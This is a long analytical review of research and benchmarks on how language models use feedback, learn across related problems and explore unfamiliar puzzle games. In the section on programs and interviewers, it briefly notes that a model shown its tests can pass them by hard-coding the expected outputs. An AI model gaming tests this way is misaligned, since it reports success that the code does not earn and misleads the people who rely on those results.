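When the answer is an essay or a program, a verdict rules out one of countless possibilities, so elimination hardly helps and the model has to work out what was wrong. Yen and colleagues measured how well models do this on DKR, the set of specialist tasks from CLBench. Their measure, *criterion repair*, is the share of the criteria failed by a model's first attempt that its best attempt met. The figures pool five models with 30 tasks each.

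| What the model receives before it tries again | Failed criteria repaired |
|---|---|
| Nothing (independent retries) | 36.5% |
| Its earlier answers and a fail verdict | 34.4% |
| A critique from a critic without the rubric | 36.8% |
| A critique from a critic with the rubric | 73.8% |

Independent retries repair over a third of the criteria because answers vary and the measure uses the best one. Verdicts and critiques without the rubric gave no detectable improvement over this on average, but the effect of these critiques differed between models. Gemini 3 Flash repaired 42.0% of the criteria with them and 30.8% without feedback, while Opus 4.7 repaired 26.0% with them and 37.2% without feedback.

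The advantage of the rubric is large, but the two conditions differed in more than access to it. Each condition started from its own first attempts. Critics who saw the rubric also gave Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 direct instructions, while critics without it asked probing questions. The other three models received questions in both conditions, and their repair still rose from 31–44% without the rubric to 70–75% with it.

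Rubrics can contain requirements that an outsider would not guess. In one DKR task, the model plays a strength coach for women, and a user who plays on a men's netball team asks for a chest training plan. The rubric requires the model to refuse and give the user's gender as the reason. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused but cited the men's team instead. A critic without the rubric would probably have accepted that answer. Even when the critic had the rubric, DeepSeek only reworded its refusal and failed all five attempts.

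In programming, a verdict alone did help Sonnet 4.6 considerably. When it learned only that its code had failed, it solved 80.7% of the problems in MBPP Pro, compared with 63.7% in independent attempts, and it also did much better on HumanEval Pro. Gemini 3 Flash gained 8 to 10 points from verdicts on the two benchmarks. For DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder Flash, the scores with verdicts were within 3.3 points of those from independent attempts.

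Yen and colleagues attribute this to Sonnet's ability to reason about why its code failed. A programmer who hears that her fix doesn't work can trace the code by hand to find the mistake, because the task description defines what the code should do. She can't discover an unwritten house rule that way. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment had no condition in which Sonnet saw its earlier code without being told whether it was correct, so some of the gain may come from seeing the code again.

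*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* shows a similar pattern and also tested answers with deliberately planted faults. The large model fixed 86.3% of these without feedback, so describing the fault added only 9 points. The small model fixed 42.7% without feedback, and describing the fault added 35 points. Naming a fault helps most when the model can fix it but wouldn't have found it on its own.

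### Guidance that models fail to use

If good feedback identifies a fault, a capable model should be able to correct it. Jiang and colleagues tested this under conditions meant to be close to ideal. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini wrote feedback. It had access to the correct answer and, for five of the nine problem sets, a full worked solution. A filter masked the final answer if it appeared in the feedback but left the intermediate steps. The five models tested included Llama 4 Maverick and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking.

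The guidance helped a lot. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, Maverick solved 14 with verdicts and 22 with guidance. But all the models levelled off below their *target accuracy*, the score of an ideal model that followed all the feedback, allowing for cases in which the feedback was faulty. The best models finished 15 to 25 points short of this target on AIME and 3 to 8 points short on GPQA. Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds.

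To find out why problems remained unsolved, the researchers used another model, o4-mini, to classify the two Claude versions' failures on four problem sets. It attributed 63% to 100% of the failures in each set to the solver not incorporating clear and accurate feedback, and up to 31% to faulty feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96% of the labels in a sample.

Jiang and colleagues call this failure *feedback resistance*. The term suggests stubbornness, but it also covers a model that tries to follow the guidance and cannot do the mathematics. On one problem set, which applies base-16 rules to ordinary multiplication, no model exceeded 20% after ten rounds. Inability seems at least as likely as stubbornness to explain that result.

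They tested several explanations:

- Overconfidence. On multiplication problems, the probability a model assigned to its first answer did not predict whether it would later correct it.
- Familiarity. Llama 3.3 was no more resistant on questions about people and things with many Wikipedia readers, which it had probably met more often in training.
- Length. The number of reasoning steps a problem needs had little connection with resistance.
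- Difficult questions. Different models got stuck on different questions, so a few bad items cannot be responsible.

Making the answers more random with each round hardly helped. Scores rose more, but stayed below the target, when the researchers drew 25 answers per round, discarded any that the model had already tried, and picked one of the rest. On multiple-choice questions, this procedure rules out wrong options for the model, so part of the rise comes from the shift in the odds described above.

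Another possible cause is that models copy text already in the transcript. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examined six small models that call software tools. None of the models' preferred outputs matched a failed call before it appeared in the transcript, but 19% matched it exactly once the call and its error message were there. Most of the effect came from the call's text, and the content of the error message made little difference. This fits İşcan's finding that small code models did worse after seeing their own failed code. Nobody has shown that the same mechanism explains the behavior of the larger models in *Feedback Friction*.

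### Why RefineBench found the opposite

RefineBench seems to contradict all this, since most large models came close to the maximum score once the feedback listed the checklist items they had failed. Lee and colleagues tested 34 models on problems from 11 fields, including law and mathematics, with an average of ten checklist items per problem. Without feedback, the models' scores changed by −2.5 to +2.6 points over five turns.

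Both studies tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In *Feedback Friction* it levelled off below its target, while in RefineBench it rose from 8.4% to 93.3%. The difference must therefore come mostly from the set-ups. RefineBench takes its feedback from the same checklist that the grader uses, so a model that follows the feedback will pass unless it breaks something else. In *Feedback Friction*, the grader checks only the final answer, which the feedback doesn't reveal, so the solver still has to do the calculation correctly.

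The tasks also differ in how much revision an error requires. An essay that omits a required point needs one more paragraph, but a wrong number in a proof may invalidate everything after it. Lee and colleagues wrote most checklist items from reference answers, so an item may reveal part of the answer.

They also ran a version in which the model received the whole checklist without learning which items it had failed. These are the scores on the fifth turn:

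| What the model receives | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 4.6% | 31.3% |
| The whole checklist | 48.2% | 75.8% |
| The items it failed | 69.7% | 94.7% |

For both models, about two thirds of the improvement came from learning the grading criteria. RefineBench's feedback largely states the task more fully. When Lee and colleagues included only half of the items in the feedback, the models fixed those and made little progress on the others.

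Some models fell short of near-perfect scores even when the feedback listed the failed items. GPT-5 had the second-highest starting score, 27.5%, but finished at 79.0%, behind o3-mini at 98.2%. Llama 3.1 8B reached only 30.1%.

Klissarov, Cook and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the closest test of *Feedback Friction* on later models in *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026). They gave a teacher model the reference solution or the hidden tests and told it to guide a student model without revealing the answer. Their checks flagged a leak in 0.3% of cases. Even with this guidance, GPT-5 and three Gemini 2.5 models failed to solve many mathematics, programming and puzzle problems. GPT-5 improved more than Gemini 2.5 Pro on difficult mathematics, although their starting scores were almost the same.

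Klissarov and colleagues then trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on such dialogues, and it nearly caught up with the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on those mathematics problems. Ordinary training on single answers brought only a small improvement. A smaller model that practiced on mathematics also got better at using feedback in programming. These results suggest that models resist feedback at least partly because they haven't been trained to use it.

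Models released in 2026 still have trouble with some corrections. *ReFormBench* (2026) tests models on correcting the format of a response, and ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6, scored between 34% and 65%. Its designers chose difficult items, so the low scores are partly intended, and format is much narrower than mathematics.

### Programs and interviewers

The source of the feedback matters as well as its content. A test program takes few resources to run and gives the same response whenever it receives the same code, but it can check only what someone thought to test. If a model is shown the tests, it can pass them by writing the expected outputs directly into its code. Yen and colleagues' software therefore ends its test reports with an instruction not to hard-code the cases.

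A model that can see the reference solution can give more flexible help. Rontogiannis, Peyrard and colleagues set this up as a job interview in *Interactive Evaluation of Large Language Models for Multi-Requirement Software Engineering Tasks*. They used the 55 tasks of DevAI, a benchmark in which models build small machine-learning programs, and wrote a reference solution for each. The interviewer sees this solution, the candidate's code and any errors from running it, and gives brief hints. The candidate revises its code until the interviewer is satisfied or the rounds run out.

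Each task has several requirements, some of which depend on others. The score is

S = (1/m) Σ_j g(r_j) · I[g(r_i) = 1 for every prerequisite r_i of r_j]

where m is the number of requirements and g(r_j) is 1 if the code meets requirement r_j and 0 otherwise. I is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it does not. In one task, the candidate must load a set of tweets, clean them, convert the words to numbers, train a classifier and save its accuracy. Cleaning, converting and training all depend directly on loading the right tweets. One hint about where to find them can therefore recover four of the five requirements.

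With GPT-4.1 mini as the interviewer, the average scores were:

| Candidate | Without hints | With hints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 35.5% | 6.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 46.8% | 54.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 55.0% | 45.6% |
| o3-mini | 55.8% | 56.7% |
| o4-mini | 50.6% | 58.9% |

Scores can fall here because the grader judges the final version, while Seq@K stops at the first success. GPT-3.5 often could not reproduce a complete program within the 5,000-token limit after each round, which probably explains its collapse better than a failure to understand the hints. The other changes are small compared with the standard deviations of 14 to 25 points across the tasks, and o3-mini's is negligible.

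The quality of the interviewer limits what such a test can show. Experts rated a sample of 100 hints at 4.32 out of 5 on average, but the reference solutions behind them met only 92.6% of the requirements. With GPT-4o mini as the interviewer, most candidates barely improved. Some hints also reveal a great deal, such as one that named the exact library, dataset and settings to use, "as shown in the reference solution". All the candidates improved most on requirements about datasets and software set-up, where hints like this provide facts they could hardly have worked out.

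### Simulated users

Many benchmarks for customer-service agents use a language model as the customer. The best known is τ-bench, in which an agent changes orders or flight bookings while following company policy. The simulated customer has a private script with a goal and some personal details. After the conversation, a program compares the final database with the correct one. The customer's replies are the agent's feedback, so a simulator that behaves oddly changes the task the agent is tested on.

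*UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) measured the size of this effect by keeping GPT-5.5 as the agent on 375 tasks from four types of business and changing only the model that played the customer. The agent's average score ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% overall, and from 58.8% to 88.6% on the retail tasks. Differences that large could easily decide which of two agents looks better if their developers used different simulators.

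They also checked whether the simulators followed their instructions. In 24.4% of the agent's successes, the simulated customer had broken at least one instruction. Most often it volunteered information too early, for instance by opening with a name and phone number that the agent was supposed to ask for. Another customer said it was turning off airplane mode but never did. Early disclosure hardly changed the success rate, but the agent made about one fewer tool call in successful conversations, so it got the same score for less work. A language model judged whether the simulators followed their instructions, and one of the researchers did only a small check of its judgments. Each task ran once per simulator.

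A simulator can follow its script perfectly and still behave unlike a person. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people recruited to play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favorable. It did worse with four models trained specifically to imitate people than with actual people, apparently because these models were poor at following the task instructions.

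The simulators were wordier and more polite than people. Only 1% of GPT-4o's turns were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15%. The simulators also included more details and rarely accused the agent of anything. Zhou and colleagues think this cooperation makes the tasks easier. Jain and Sandhu's results suggest that early disclosure alone is not the main reason, since it had little effect on success.

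Simulators also rate the service more generously than people do. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as much more human-like than people did, although it was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task. In a small trial, a prompt based on the study's findings that told a simulator to act more like a person made some of its habits more realistic but lowered its overall similarity to people from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point index.

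Simulated customers can understate or overstate how often an agent succeeds with people. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) selected 18 retail tasks by how often GPT-4o, as the agent, succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer. They chose three tasks for each number of successes from zero to five, so the simulated average was 50%. With people in the United States as customers, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time. It succeeded 30.8% of the time on the tasks it had always failed with the simulator, but only 39.0% of the time on those it had solved in three of the five runs.

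Part of this pattern is a selection effect. A task that an agent failed five times in a row can only look easier in a new test, whoever plays the customer. With only three tasks per level, one unusual task can also change the result considerably.

The agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English, almost exactly the simulated average, but on 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second figure comes from only 22 participants. The gap between dialects remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty, and a test with a single simulated customer cannot show it because it produces only one score.

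In both studies with people, the participants were acting out a script and had no real order or flight at stake. Each study also compared people with simulators using a single main agent. Scores shifted when people replaced simulators, but the results don't establish whether the ranking of agents would change. Zhou and colleagues recommend checking this by having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with each agent.

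## Measuring learning across related problems

Feedback on one problem can also help with the next one. Once a reviewer has explained the month-end error in the invoice code, the new programmer should fix the next date bug faster, even in another part of the program. To measure this learning, a test needs problems that have something in common and a way to separate learning from other causes of score changes.

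### Seven problems in a row

*EvaLearn* has 648 problems arranged in 182 sequences of seven. Each sequence covers one of six types of problem: summarization, classification, information extraction, logical reasoning, mathematics, and sequential reasoning, such as following directions through a maze. Logical reasoning makes up 102 of the sequences. The designers started with real user questions and kept those that four annotators all thought people could get better at with practice. One sequence, for example, consists of sliding puzzles with different grids, symbols and starting positions.

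The model answers each problem once and then moves on. GPT-4o grades the answer against a rubric, and human checkers found its grades right more than 95% of the time. Nine models from early 2025 or before took the test under four conditions. These are the overall scores of five of them:

| Model | Each problem alone | Three fixed examples | Earlier problems with correct answers | Earlier problems with feedback on its answers |
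|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 54.3% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 64.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28.4% | 31.1% | 31.1% | 35.6% |
| GPT-4o | 32.6% | 32.9% | 28.3% | 32.7% |
| Doubao-1.5-Thinking-Pro | 57.1% | 51.4% | 54.3% | 51.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.7% | 41.9% | 48.2% | 46.4% |

With feedback, o3-mini scored 10.5 points higher than when it solved each problem in isolation. Showing it the same three worked examples throughout produced more than half of that gain, and showing it the correct answers to all the earlier problems in the sequence helped no more than those three examples. Only the remaining 4.8 points required feedback on its own work.

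Seven of the nine models scored higher with feedback than with correct answers. The exceptions, DeepSeek-R1 and Doubao-1.5-Thinking-Pro, did best with no earlier material. Four models' scores changed by two points or less between working alone and working with feedback, and two points is about the standard error of one score on 648 problems.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 9.3 points lower with feedback. Researchers call this *negative transfer*, meaning that earlier experience makes later performance worse. But the experience itself may not have caused the drop, because R1's score fell even more, by 13.8 points, with three fixed examples. R1 seems to have done worse with any added material in the prompt.

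One case study in *EvaLearn* shows how earlier answers can lead a model to a wrong answer. On a sliding puzzle, R1 predicted that the solution would probably resemble the previous one, which had several upward moves. It submitted eleven moves, the first three of them up. The blank square started in the third row, so the third move would have taken it off the board. *EvaLearn* presents this as an example of learning from experience, but R1 seems to have copied the pattern of the earlier solution.

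### What the five metrics pick up

*EvaLearn* defines five metrics:

- *Overall accuracy* is the share of correct answers across all sequences and positions.
- The *slope* comes from a straight line fitted to the accuracy at positions one to seven. It gives the change in percentage points per position.
- The *position of the first success* is an average over the sequences, with 8 for a sequence in which the model solves nothing.
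- The *longest streak* is the average length of the longest run of correct answers in a sequence.
- *Post-warmup accuracy* leaves out the first K problems of each sequence.

We can test these metrics by working out what a model that learns nothing would score. If it solves each problem with probability p, its first success comes on average at position

(1 − (1 − p)^8) / p

At o3-mini's accuracy with feedback (p = 0.648), the no-learning figure is 1.54. Its actual figure was 1.57, the best of the nine models. Accounting for o3-mini's different accuracy on each of the six types raises the no-learning figure to 1.58. The metric therefore adds no information about o3-mini's learning beyond its accuracy.

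The position of the first success can even make a model that learns look worse than one that doesn't. Suppose a model solves 54.3% of first problems and about 66.5% of later ones, which gives it the same 64.8% average as the model that learns nothing. Its first success comes at position 1.69 on average, later than the other model's, because it starts out weaker.

The longest streak has a similar problem. A model with o3-mini's accuracy on each type and no learning would average 3.31, and o3-mini scored 3.42, a difference well within sampling error. The published averages also may not follow the stated formula. GPT-4o's average streak is given as 2.58, but at 32.7% accuracy it solved only 2.29 problems per sequence, and a streak can't be longer than the number of correct answers. Giving the six types equal weight would roughly reproduce 2.58. With that weighting, the model with no learning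 would beat o3-mini on both metrics, with an average first success at 1.50 and an average streak of 3.67.

The slope is the most direct measure of learning during a sequence. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the steepest overall slope, at 2.08 points per position, or about 12 points from the first problem to the last. If the answers were independent, that slope would be roughly three standard errors above zero, so the improvement is probably real. The slopes for single task types are much less reliable. *EvaLearn* reports meaningful learning by Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thinking version on sequential reasoning, with a slope of 1.89, but that slope is based on only 17 sequences and has a standard error of about 2.3.

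### When the problems get harder

A slope reflects learning only if the problems are equally difficult at every position. Suppose a series runs from easy to hard, and each problem solved along the way adds five points to a learner's chance on later ones:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance without learning | 80% | 75% | 70% | 65% | 60% | 55% | 50% |
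| Chance with learning | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Difference | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 |

The learner has a slope of zero even though it scores 30 points higher on the last problem than it would have without learning. If the same problems ran from hard to easy, a model that learned nothing would have a slope of +5.

*EvaLearn* puts the problems in random order, so difficulty should roughly even out over 182 sequences. Randomizing is much less effective with 17 sequences, and it can't be used for a series with a natural order, such as a company's sales year by year. The gain, which is the difference in the bottom row, doesn't depend on the order, but it requires a second, stateless run of the same problems.

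### Building a series with something to learn

Continual Learning Bench, which Asawa and colleagues published in June 2026, uses gain as its main measure. It has six tasks, each a series of 12 to 120 problems. The problems in each task must share a hidden structure that no model could know from training but that early problems reveal through feedback such as failed tests. Any system should therefore start far below the best possible score, a criterion the designers call *headroom*.

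Two or three experts in the field then reviewed each task. They judged whether it was realistic, whether knowledge from early problems would help with later ones, and whether the improvement would be large enough to measure.

| Task | Problems | What a system can learn | What changes along the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database questions | 40 | How the tables store their data | A migration after question 20 |
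| Bug fixes | 19 | Where the code and tests are | A second codebase after nine fixes |
| Radio monitoring | 90 | Which channels exist, including silent ones | More channels become active |
| Survival estimates | 20 | What affects survival in a fictional disease | Five studies with different patients and column names |
| Poker | 120 | The opponent's fixed habits | Four changes of opponent |
| Sales forecasts | 12 | Growth rates by product and city | Which store's data is visible |

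The bug fixes meet the headroom criterion least convincingly. They come from SWE-bench, an existing benchmark, and from two public Python projects. Models may have seen those projects' code in training.

The database task shows how the criteria work. An agent answers questions about Amazon products using an unfamiliar SQLite database. Column names are abbreviated, so "price" becomes "prc". Prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for the other two product groups. Some columns are traps, such as an outdated average rating that exists for only 30% of office products. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries before answering each question. A correct answer after q queries scores 1 − q/15, and a wrong answer scores 0.

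In Question 8, the agent must count the verified purchases in Electronics. An agent that remembers the right table and column needs one query and earns 0.93, while one that has to find them again might need three and earn 0.80.

After question 20, a migration changes the database. This is an example of *concept drift*, a change that makes some of what the system has learned wrong. An agent with perfect memory can then do worse than one that checks the database again. Electronics gets a new column with updated prices, but the old column stays in place, so a query that worked before still runs but returns an outdated price. For musical instruments, the review dates move into separate year and month columns, and 30% of the original timestamps disappear.

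A task can also seem to drift when it doesn't. In the radio task, new channels show up in later scans, but the correct list of channels stays the same throughout.

### Gain and normalized gain

For each problem, the gain is

g_t = stateful reward on problem t − stateless reward on problem t

A hard problem lowers both rewards, so its difficulty largely cancels out. In the example above, the gain on question 8 is 0.93 − 0.80, or 0.13.

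The tasks use different units, from poker winnings to forecasting error, so Asawa and colleagues divide each task's gain by the room for improvement:

normalized gain = (mean stateful reward − mean stateless reward) / (maximum reward − mean stateless reward)

Cupiał and colleagues make the same correction for retries. On the database task, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running the model Sonnet 4.6, earned 22.05 points out of 40 with its history and 8.20 without. Its normalized gain was 43.6%, or 13.85 of the 31.80 points it could still have gained.

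A second score, normalized reward, uses GPT-5.4's stateless score as a fixed reference in place of the system's own. It measures how well a system performs, whether or not it learned during the run.

Systems sometimes can't reach the maximum score. A perfect database score requires answering every question correctly without a single query, including the first question about an unknown database. A system with a normalized gain of 25% may therefore have missed less than three quarters of what it could have learned. Asawa and colleagues are working on human scores for some tasks, which would give a more realistic upper limit.

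### What the systems achieved

Asawa and colleagues tested twelve combinations of model and memory method. The simplest method, plain context, keeps the whole history in the prompt. The notepad method lets the model rewrite its own notes at each step. Mem0 automatically extracts facts and retrieves the ten most relevant. ACE maintains a playbook of lessons and updates it after every problem. The table shows seven of the twelve combinations, with 95% intervals.

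| Memory | Model | Normalized gain | Normalized reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain context | Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% ± 3.6 | 22.3% ± 4.1 | $30 |
| Claude Code | Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% ± 5.7 | 19.0% ± 7.1 | $39 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | 15.1% ± 6.4 | $18 |
| Plain context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18 |
| Notepad | Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% ± 3.4 | 3.5% ± 5.7 | $32 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% ± 2.5 | 4.6% ± 2.7 | $63 |
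| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% ± 3.0 | 8.0% ± 3.3 | $14 |

The best system captured 25.4% of the available headroom, but its lead over Claude Code is well within the intervals. Gains differed greatly between tasks. For plain context with Sonnet 4.6, the normalized gain was 71% for sales forecasting, 7% for survival estimates and 3% for poker. Sales forecasting alone accounts for nearly half of the average. In that task, each year's export covers one store and older exports disappear, so a system that saves its files has far more data than one that starts fresh, and much of the gain could come from good record-keeping.

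The public leaderboard still listed the same twelve systems in late November 2026, with nothing newer than Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. Its averages differ from those in the paper. Plain context and Claude Code, both with Sonnet 4.6, now share the highest gain at 24.1%, and the notepad with Sonnet 4.6 has a reward of 13.2% instead of 3.5%. The radio task's results are identical, so the new averages probably reflect a scoring change elsewhere rather than a full set of new runs.

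### How a weak baseline flatters the gain

In the original results, the notepad with Sonnet 4.6 had a gain of 18.2% but a reward of only 3.5%, largely because of the survival task. On that task, it had the highest gain of all twelve systems, +0.80, but the lowest total reward, −0.78. Its history raised its score from a stateless −1.58, but even the higher score was well below zero, which it would have earned by predicting the study's average survival for every group of patients.

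The same model with plain context scored +0.58 without history. If we use that score as the notepad's baseline on this one task, the notepad's gain on the task becomes negative, and its overall gain falls from 18.2% to 7.0%.

The notepad may hurt the model even when there is nothing to remember from earlier problems, or the baseline may have been an unlucky run. Asawa and colleagues ran all but one of the stateful systems five times on every task but ran each stateless baseline only once, and their intervals leave out the uncertainty in that single run. This uncertainty seems to matter on the bug-fixing task, where the stateless totals with GPT-5.4 ranged from 8.1 for Mem0 to 10.0 for ACE. Mem0 had the larger gain, 3.0 compared with 1.6, although ACE had the higher reward. If both were measured against plain context's baseline of 9.45, ACE would have the larger gain.

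Comparing each system with its own baseline isolates what the history adds, even if the harness makes the model worse in general. But a company choosing between systems also needs to know the reward, because a system that improves a lot from a very low start can still score below one that learns nothing.

### Plain context and memory systems

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context outperforms dedicated memory systems. Their data support this well for ACE and the notepad but less well for Mem0. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 and plain context had almost the same gain. Normalized reward, which uses the same baseline for both, was higher for plain context (20.1% versus 15.1%), but the intervals overlap widely.

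Huang and Ma (2026), in *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents*, tested six methods on the same six tasks with four models. They use one stateless baseline per model for all methods, averaged over five runs, which removes the distortion described above. They also introduce a memory method of their own, RIKA. These are the normalized rewards:

| Method | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | MiniMax M3 | Gemini 3 Flash |
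|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain context | 18.3% | 7.4% | 4.3% | 8.4% |
| Best of four existing memory methods | 14.0% | 4.9% | 8.2% | 8.4% |
| RIKA | 23.2% | 14.1% | 16.3% | 13.0% |

Plain context beat all four existing methods with two of the models, tied with Mem0 on one, and lost to ACE on MiniMax M3. The GPT-5.4 column adds little new evidence. Its results for plain context, Mem0 and ACE match the original results to three decimals on five of the six tasks, so they probably come from the same runs.

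RIKA came first with every model, which shows that a memory system can beat plain context. Its advantage is clear for three models, but for GPT-5.4 the intervals just touch. However, RIKA's inventors ran the comparison and also tried out its settings on three of the six tasks.

They attribute the weakness of other systems to storing too many bad lessons. To test this, they removed one stored claim at a time and reran later problems with and without it. They counted a claim as harmful if the whole 95% interval for its effect was below zero, which would happen by chance for only about 2.5% of claims with no effect. Between 12% and 33% of claims were harmful, depending on the system and the task. Mem0 had the lowest rates, and Trace2Skill, which turns past work into written skills, had the highest on two of the three tasks.

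RIKA treats observations and generalizations differently. If a system sees that a table stores prices in cents, RIKA makes that fact available at once. It withholds a rule that goes beyond what the system saw, such as "pending orders never count as revenue", until the rule's supporting cases outnumber its contradictions by three. When Huang and Ma made every claim available immediately, the database score of DeepSeek V4 Flash fell from 0.281 to 0.225.

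In poker, learning the wrong lessons can make a model play worse. Gemini 3 Flash won 1.64 big blinds (the larger forced bet) per hand when it remembered nothing, but less than one with each of the six methods, including RIKA and plain context. In the original study, Sonnet 4.6's winnings over 120 hands fell from 317 big blinds to 115 with the notepad. With plain context, they rose slightly, from 317 to 340.

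Other studies also found that agents do better with a memory system than with no memory, but found no clear advantage over giving them the full history. In *Memory Matters, but Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026), the memory system Mem0 raised average progress on a set of tasks from 0.238 to 0.316, although agents still rarely completed a whole task. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) ran DeepSeek V4 Flash once with each setup on LongMemEval, a test of remembering past conversations. The model scored 0.666 with the full history, 0.656 with the best memory system and 0.594 with Mem0.

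All of this applies to histories that fit, or nearly fit, in the prompt. The longest series in Continual Learning Bench has 120 poker hands. An assistant that works in the same company for a year would accumulate too much history to keep in the prompt and would have to discard or summarize most of it.

### Stability and plasticity

Two systems can have the same gain for different reasons. One may carry old knowledge into new situations, while the other forgets it but adapts quickly. Researchers call the first ability *stability* and the second *plasticity*. Asawa and colleagues separate them by dividing each series into stages, such as the questions before and after the database migration. Stability is the part of the gain that comes from the first problem of each stage, when the system has only its older knowledge to rely on. Plasticity is the part from all the other problems. For either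 group of problems,

share of gain = f × (mean stateful reward − mean stateless reward) / (maximum reward − overall mean stateless reward)

where f is the fraction of the task's problems in that group and the means in the numerator cover only those problems. The two shares add up to the normalized gain.

The notepad with Sonnet 4.6 was the most stable system, while plain context and Claude Code were the most plastic. ACE, and plain context with GPT-5.4, showed almost no stability. They gained an advantage within a stage but lost it when conditions changed.

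This division is based on little data. The six tasks have 20 stages in total, so stability depends on 20 of the 301 problems. Six of those 20 are the first problem of a task, when the system has no history, so any difference from the stateless run is noise. The small fraction f also limits the stability score. On the database task, question 21 is the only one that tests old knowledge at the start of a new stage, so even a perfect result could add only about three points to the normalized gain.

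Individual runs show more clearly what goes wrong. In the sales task, one agent scored 0.945 and decided it had predicted too many sales of a king-size bed frame in New York. It changed its five-year forecast to about 230 sales every year and scored 0.936. It then decided it had predicted too few, and forecast growth from 321 to 580. It had data from several earlier years but gave more weight to the latest score. That single score covered 75 forecasts, so the agent couldn't tell from it which one was wrong.

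### Other ways to build a series

Asawa and colleagues describe LifelongAgentBench (2025) as organized around a list of named skills, such as particular database and command-line operations. A model may know these well from training, so success can reflect general skill as much as learning during the test. SWE-Bench-CL (2025) is closer to their own design. According to *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), it groups programming issues from the same code repository into sequences. But it scores each fix only as right or wrong, a measure Asawa and colleagues consider saturated. Their bug-fixing task counts steps, so a system that already solves every issue can still improve by solving them in fewer steps.

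*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests newer models on 120 tasks written by more than 50 professionals. Each task has five levels, with later levels building on earlier work, and a system has to pass each level to unlock the next. Giving systems feedback and one revision after a failure raised the share of levels passed by a median of 5.3 percentage points across 17 combinations of model and harness. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the levels and finished all five in 23.3% of the tasks.

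These completion rates combine learning with general ability, because no stateless score is subtracted from them. The locked levels also make the rates lower than the pass rate on the levels a system reaches. A system that learned nothing but passed three quarters of the levels it reached would clear 45.8% of all levels and finish 23.7% of the tasks, which is almost what Claude Code achieved.

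## Exploring unfamiliar environments, and what the agent may remember

In the tests described so far, the agent is told which problem to solve, even when it has to explore an unfamiliar database to find the answer. ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, gives the agent no rules and no description of the goal.

### A game from the agent's side

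In each turn of the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the agent receives the current level number and a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors, written out as text. It replies with one action, which is pressing one of up to five keys, undoing, or clicking on a cell. The official instructions begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The other three sentences only explain how replies work.

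Suppose the agent presses a key and a blue block moves up one cell. It presses another key and nothing happens. A wall may be in the way, or the key may work only next to certain objects. The agent has to try more moves to find out, and it also has to guess the goal. The start of the next level is the clearest confirmation it gets. Nothing in the game changes between moves, so quick reactions don't matter.

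Every game has at least six levels. The first is easy on purpose and works as a tutorial. In one public game, a player who presses keys at random has a 1 in 355 chance of finishing the first level. For later levels, the designers limit that chance to 1 in 10,000.

Later levels combine lessons from earlier ones. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a maze game with guards and moving patrols. GPT-6 Astra, which had coding tools in this run, first wrote a program to find its way through the maze. It then added rules for combat, followed by a model of how the patrols move.

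The designers also try to make prior knowledge useless. They avoid letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". To check that two games differ enough, they ask whether one program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. If so, the games are probably too similar.

### The human baseline and the three sets of games

The foundation paid members of the public to play candidate games at a test center in San Francisco. Altogether, 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidates. Ten people tried each game, and it could enter the benchmark only if at least two of them finished every level without having seen the game before. ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two people solved each one. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* adds that most of the games were solved by many more than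 two people.

Each level has a baseline number of actions. To set it, the testers rank everyone who finished the level from fewest actions to most and take the upper median, which is the third-place count among four or five people. If only two people finished, the baseline is the higher of their two counts.

Anyone can play the 25 public games. Another 55 are semi-private, and the foundation uses them to test commercial models through their providers' interfaces. It uses the last 55, which are fully private, for its yearly competition. The public games are easier. With the same harness, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which set it came from.

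### Computing one game's score

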